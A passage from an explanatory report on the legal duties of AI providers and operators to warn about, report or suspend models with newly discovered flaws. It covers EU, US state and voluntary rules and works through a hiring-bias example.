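| Low | Working or not needed | Passed | More than 4 months | Move if the improvements justify the work |
| High | Working | Failed on something important | More than 4 months | Stay, and test each new release |
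| High | Partial | Passed | Any | Make a controlled move and keep the safeguard until the old version is no longer the fallback |
| High | Partial | Failed or not yet run | More than 4 months | Restrict the feature while testing other versions |
| Critical | None | Passed | Any | Suspend the feature, then bring it back on the newer version after approval |
| Critical | None | Failed or not yet run | Any | Suspend the feature and use a fallback that does not share the flaw |
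| Low, or high with a working safeguard | Working or not needed | Passed | Less than 4 months | Start the controlled move now |
| Low or high | Any | Failed or not yet run | Less than 4 months | Test several candidates at once and prepare to run without a model |

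## Who must be told, and what do laws and standards require?

Most AI laws that apply in December 2026 require providers to tell the authorities after a system has caused serious harm. Very few require a provider to tell operators about a flaw before it harms anyone, and the main European rule that will require this does not apply until December 2027. The rules differ by country, industry and use, so an operator should have a lawyer confirm which ones cover its system.

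### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The Act calls the operator of such a system its "deployer" and the company that puts it on the market or into service under its own name its "provider". The provider may not be the company that trained the model. If a software company builds a CV-scoring tool on a Claude model, the software company is the tool's provider, Anthropic is the model's provider, and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer. An employer that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

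The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, "without undue delay", tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. These duties apply even if nobody has been harmed. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

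Article 26 ties monitoring to the provider's instructions, so a deployer may have no duty to search for research papers unless the instructions mention it. But once someone on its staff has read a credible paper about the model version it uses, the company would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a risk. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short, since the country bias in the sentiment model became public more than two years after the model's release.

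A flaw in a system can also trigger a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 72, as quoted in Standard Intelligence's *Post-Market Monitoring*, requires providers to collect and analyse data from deployers or "through other sources" throughout a system's lifetime. Published research is an obvious such source. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

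Article 73 applies once harm has occurred. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly an unlawful practice that harms people in several EU countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first. While investigating, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, so it should save the pinned version's full configuration before replacing anything.

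The definition of a serious incident in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination can therefore require a report even if nobody is physically hurt.

### A delay that favours old versions

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Articles 20 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

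The date for Article 73 is less clear, because the amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates as for the other duties. The later dates make more sense, because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, and without them a provider cannot know whether Article 73 covers its product. The Commission's guidance on Article 73 reports has been a draft since September 2025.

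The amended Act also exempts many older systems. It covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore leave a hiring tool from 2026 on its original model and avoid these duties for years. Moving to a newer model might count as a significant change, which gives the company a legal reason to keep the old version even if the new one is safer. The company can usually keep a hosted model only until its provider retires it, but an open-weight model has no retirement date.

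### Providers of general-purpose models

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have had separate duties as providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could affect people across the EU. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

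The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives that phrase specific deadlines. A provider that signs it agrees to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten, and other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights, within 15. Providers send these reports to the authorities, not to operators. The Code is voluntary, but providers may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55 until a harmonised European standard exists, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

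Article 53 is more useful to companies that build on a model. As RGPD's *Article 53* sets out, providers must keep information about the model up to date and make it available to companies that intend to use it in their own AI systems. Signatories of the Code also agree to answer these companies' requests for necessary further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A company that builds hiring tools could therefore ask the model's provider whether a published bias affects its pinned version. But the company has to know about the bias before it can ask, because a provider can make updated information available without alerting anyone to the change.

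### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers AI

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of "products with digital elements" on the EU market. Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* lists software, hardware and remote data processing solutions among them. An AI coding tool that people install on their computers would normally qualify, together with the manufacturer's servers it needs to work. A model that customers reach only through an API is usually a service, which the Act doesn't cover unless it is part of such a product. The Act exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a weights file on its own, because it defines software as computer code.

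Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Clewline's *Article 14 Vulnerability Reporting*, a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. It must also tell affected users, who could include an operator.

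These duties apply only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. If a researcher shows that hidden text can hijack an installed AI agent, the manufacturer does not have to report it until somebody uses the method in a real attack. Bias in a model would not trigger these duties, because it involves no attacker. From 11 December 2027, when the rest of the Act applies, manufacturers will also have to publish details of the vulnerabilities they fix, including those nobody has exploited, and identify the affected products.

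### State laws and bank guidance in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt (McGuireWoods, 2025). Such incidents include a catastrophic risk that has come about and a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), but an unfair loan letter would not qualify.

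Operators will learn little from these reports. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* exempts them from the public records law. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries, but it will combine the incidents and remove names, so an operator could hardly match an incident to a particular model version.

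Federal guidance on model risk for banks excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Three banking regulators issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 version (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It covers validation, monitoring and products from outside suppliers, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is in effect voluntary, since regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

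If the bank with the loan letters is American, the guidance therefore covers the conventional model used to refuse the loan but not the LLM used to explain the refusal. Regulators' general expectations about risk management still apply to the LLM, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules also require lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal or tell them how to get those reasons, so a letter with a false reason could break the law even if an LLM wrote it. As of April, the regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

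Colorado comes closest to requiring advance warning. Its new law on automated decisions, signed by the governor on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers of tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to tell each deployer the tool's known limitations and risks. Developers must also notify each deployer "within a reasonable time" of material updates and of changes to the tool's limitations or risk mitigation. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them.

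The law does not set a number of days, and it does not make clear whether a newly discovered bias counts as a change to a tool's limitations. Leaving out a bias because it was always there would defeat much of the purpose of the notice, but a developer could argue that nothing has changed. The law adds no new duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply instead, and that deployers no longer have to complete the lengthy impact assessments that the state's 2024 law would have required.

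### Voluntary standards and government advice

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but a customer can require certification in a contract. Organisations that follow it are expected to monitor their AI systems in operation, repeat risk assessments at planned intervals, give outsiders a way to report harmful effects, and plan how to tell users about incidents. An auditor could reasonably ask a certified bank how it learns of new flaws in its models, but the standard does not list sources for the bank to follow.

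NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary, but it is more specific on this point. It recommends that organisations regularly monitor the pre-trained models they build on. SB 53 gives both documents some indirect legal weight. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that address recognised standards such as these two.

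Government security advice focuses mainly on updates. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in 2024, recommends a full evaluation before an operator moves to a new model version. The UK government's 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI asks developers to notify system operators of security updates. Both documents are voluntary, and update notices do not help with a bias or jailbreak that the developer has not fixed.

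### A hiring tool that scores one group lower

Suppose a software vendor builds a CV-scoring tool on a pinned version of a hosted model and launches it in the EU in January 2028, too late for the exemption for older systems. A retailer in Ireland uses the tool to decide whom to interview. In March, a university publishes a paper showing that the model gives lower scores to CVs with names common in one ethnic group.

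| Date in 2028 | What happens | Who must tell whom |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The paper appears | Nobody has to alert the retailer yet. The model's provider has to keep its documentation up to date |
| 8 March | The retailer tests 500 pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name, and finds an average gap of four points out of 100 | The retailer suspends the tool and tells the vendor and the Irish authority without undue delay |
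| 10 March | The vendor confirms the gap and concludes that the tool breaches the Act | The vendor immediately corrects or withdraws the tool, and tells its other customers and the authority |
| 3 April | The retailer reviews past applications and finds that people from the group lost interviews because of their scores | The retailer immediately tells the vendor, then the authority |
| 18 April at the latest | The vendor has investigated the link between the tool and the lost interviews | The vendor reports a serious incident to the authority, which has seven days to take appropriate measures |

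The vendor must report as soon as a link is reasonably likely, which its own tests in March may already have shown, so it should not wait until 18 April. It should count the 15 days from the date the retailer learned of the harm, since Article 73 refers to the deployer's awareness as well as the provider's. If the model has systemic risk and its provider learns of the incident, the provider may have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55.

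The weakest point in this timeline is 10 March, because the Act doesn't specify how large a gap in scores must be to count as a breach. The vendor could decide that four points is acceptable and tell nobody. The retailer's notice to the authority on 8 March guards against that. The retailer used invented CVs, but the amended Act also gives deployers a legal basis for using sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

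Article 26 requires the retailer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them, but not to tell them later that the system was biased. The retailer should tell them anyway and reconsider their applications, since people who do not know about the bias cannot challenge it under discrimination law.

If the same paper had appeared in December 2026, neither Article 20 nor Article 26 would have applied. The vendor could have stayed silent without breaching either article, and neither would have required the retailer to suspend the tool. The retailer would still have been subject to discrimination law, so it would have carried much of the legal risk with no right under the Act to a warning.

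In Colorado, from January 2027, the vendor would have to tell the retailer within a reasonable time if the tool's limitations changed. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the retailer would have to explain the tool's role in the decision and how to request more information, including the tool's version number if it has one. The applicant could use that number to check whether researchers had found a bias in that version, but it may identify only the vendor's tool and not the model inside it.

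### Which rules require a warning before an incident?

None of the rules described here that apply on 5 December 2026 clearly requires a provider to alert operators to a new flaw in a specific version when no incident has occurred. The table shows how close each rule comes to requiring this.

| Rule | Would operators receive a warning before an incident? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems only, and only if the flaw puts the system in breach of the Act |
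| AI Act, Article 53 | Only if they ask for the current documentation | It serves companies that build AI systems, and requires no alert |
| AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | No | Reports go to authorities after serious incidents |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | No, only after an attack | Security flaws in products |
| Cyber Resilience Act, disclosure of fixes | Yes, from December 2027 | Security flaws in products, once a fix exists |
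| California SB 53 | No | Confidential reports to the state |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Probably, from January 2027 | Tools meant for important decisions, with no fixed deadline |

If Anthropic confirmed that claude-sonnet-4-6 explains less to older applicants, almost none of these requirements would cover the bank's letters. Colorado's law excludes the routine communication of decisions, which is all the letter system does. The system would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, because another model has already decided who gets a loan. Bias is not a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, and nothing catastrophic has happened to require a report under SB 53. Anthropic would have to keep its documentation up to date for companies in the EU that build on the model, but the bank would have to look for the change itself.

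If the law required a notice for every flaw, operators could receive so many that they stopped reading them, and a detailed warning about an unfixed jailbreak could help attackers. The developer of an open-weight model may also not know who has downloaded it. A narrower duty is still possible for hosted models, because the provider's records show which accounts call each version. The provider could send those customers a short warning about a confirmed serious flaw without describing how to exploit it. Until a law requires this, an operator has to get the provider to promise such warnings in its contract or find the flaw through its own monitoring.
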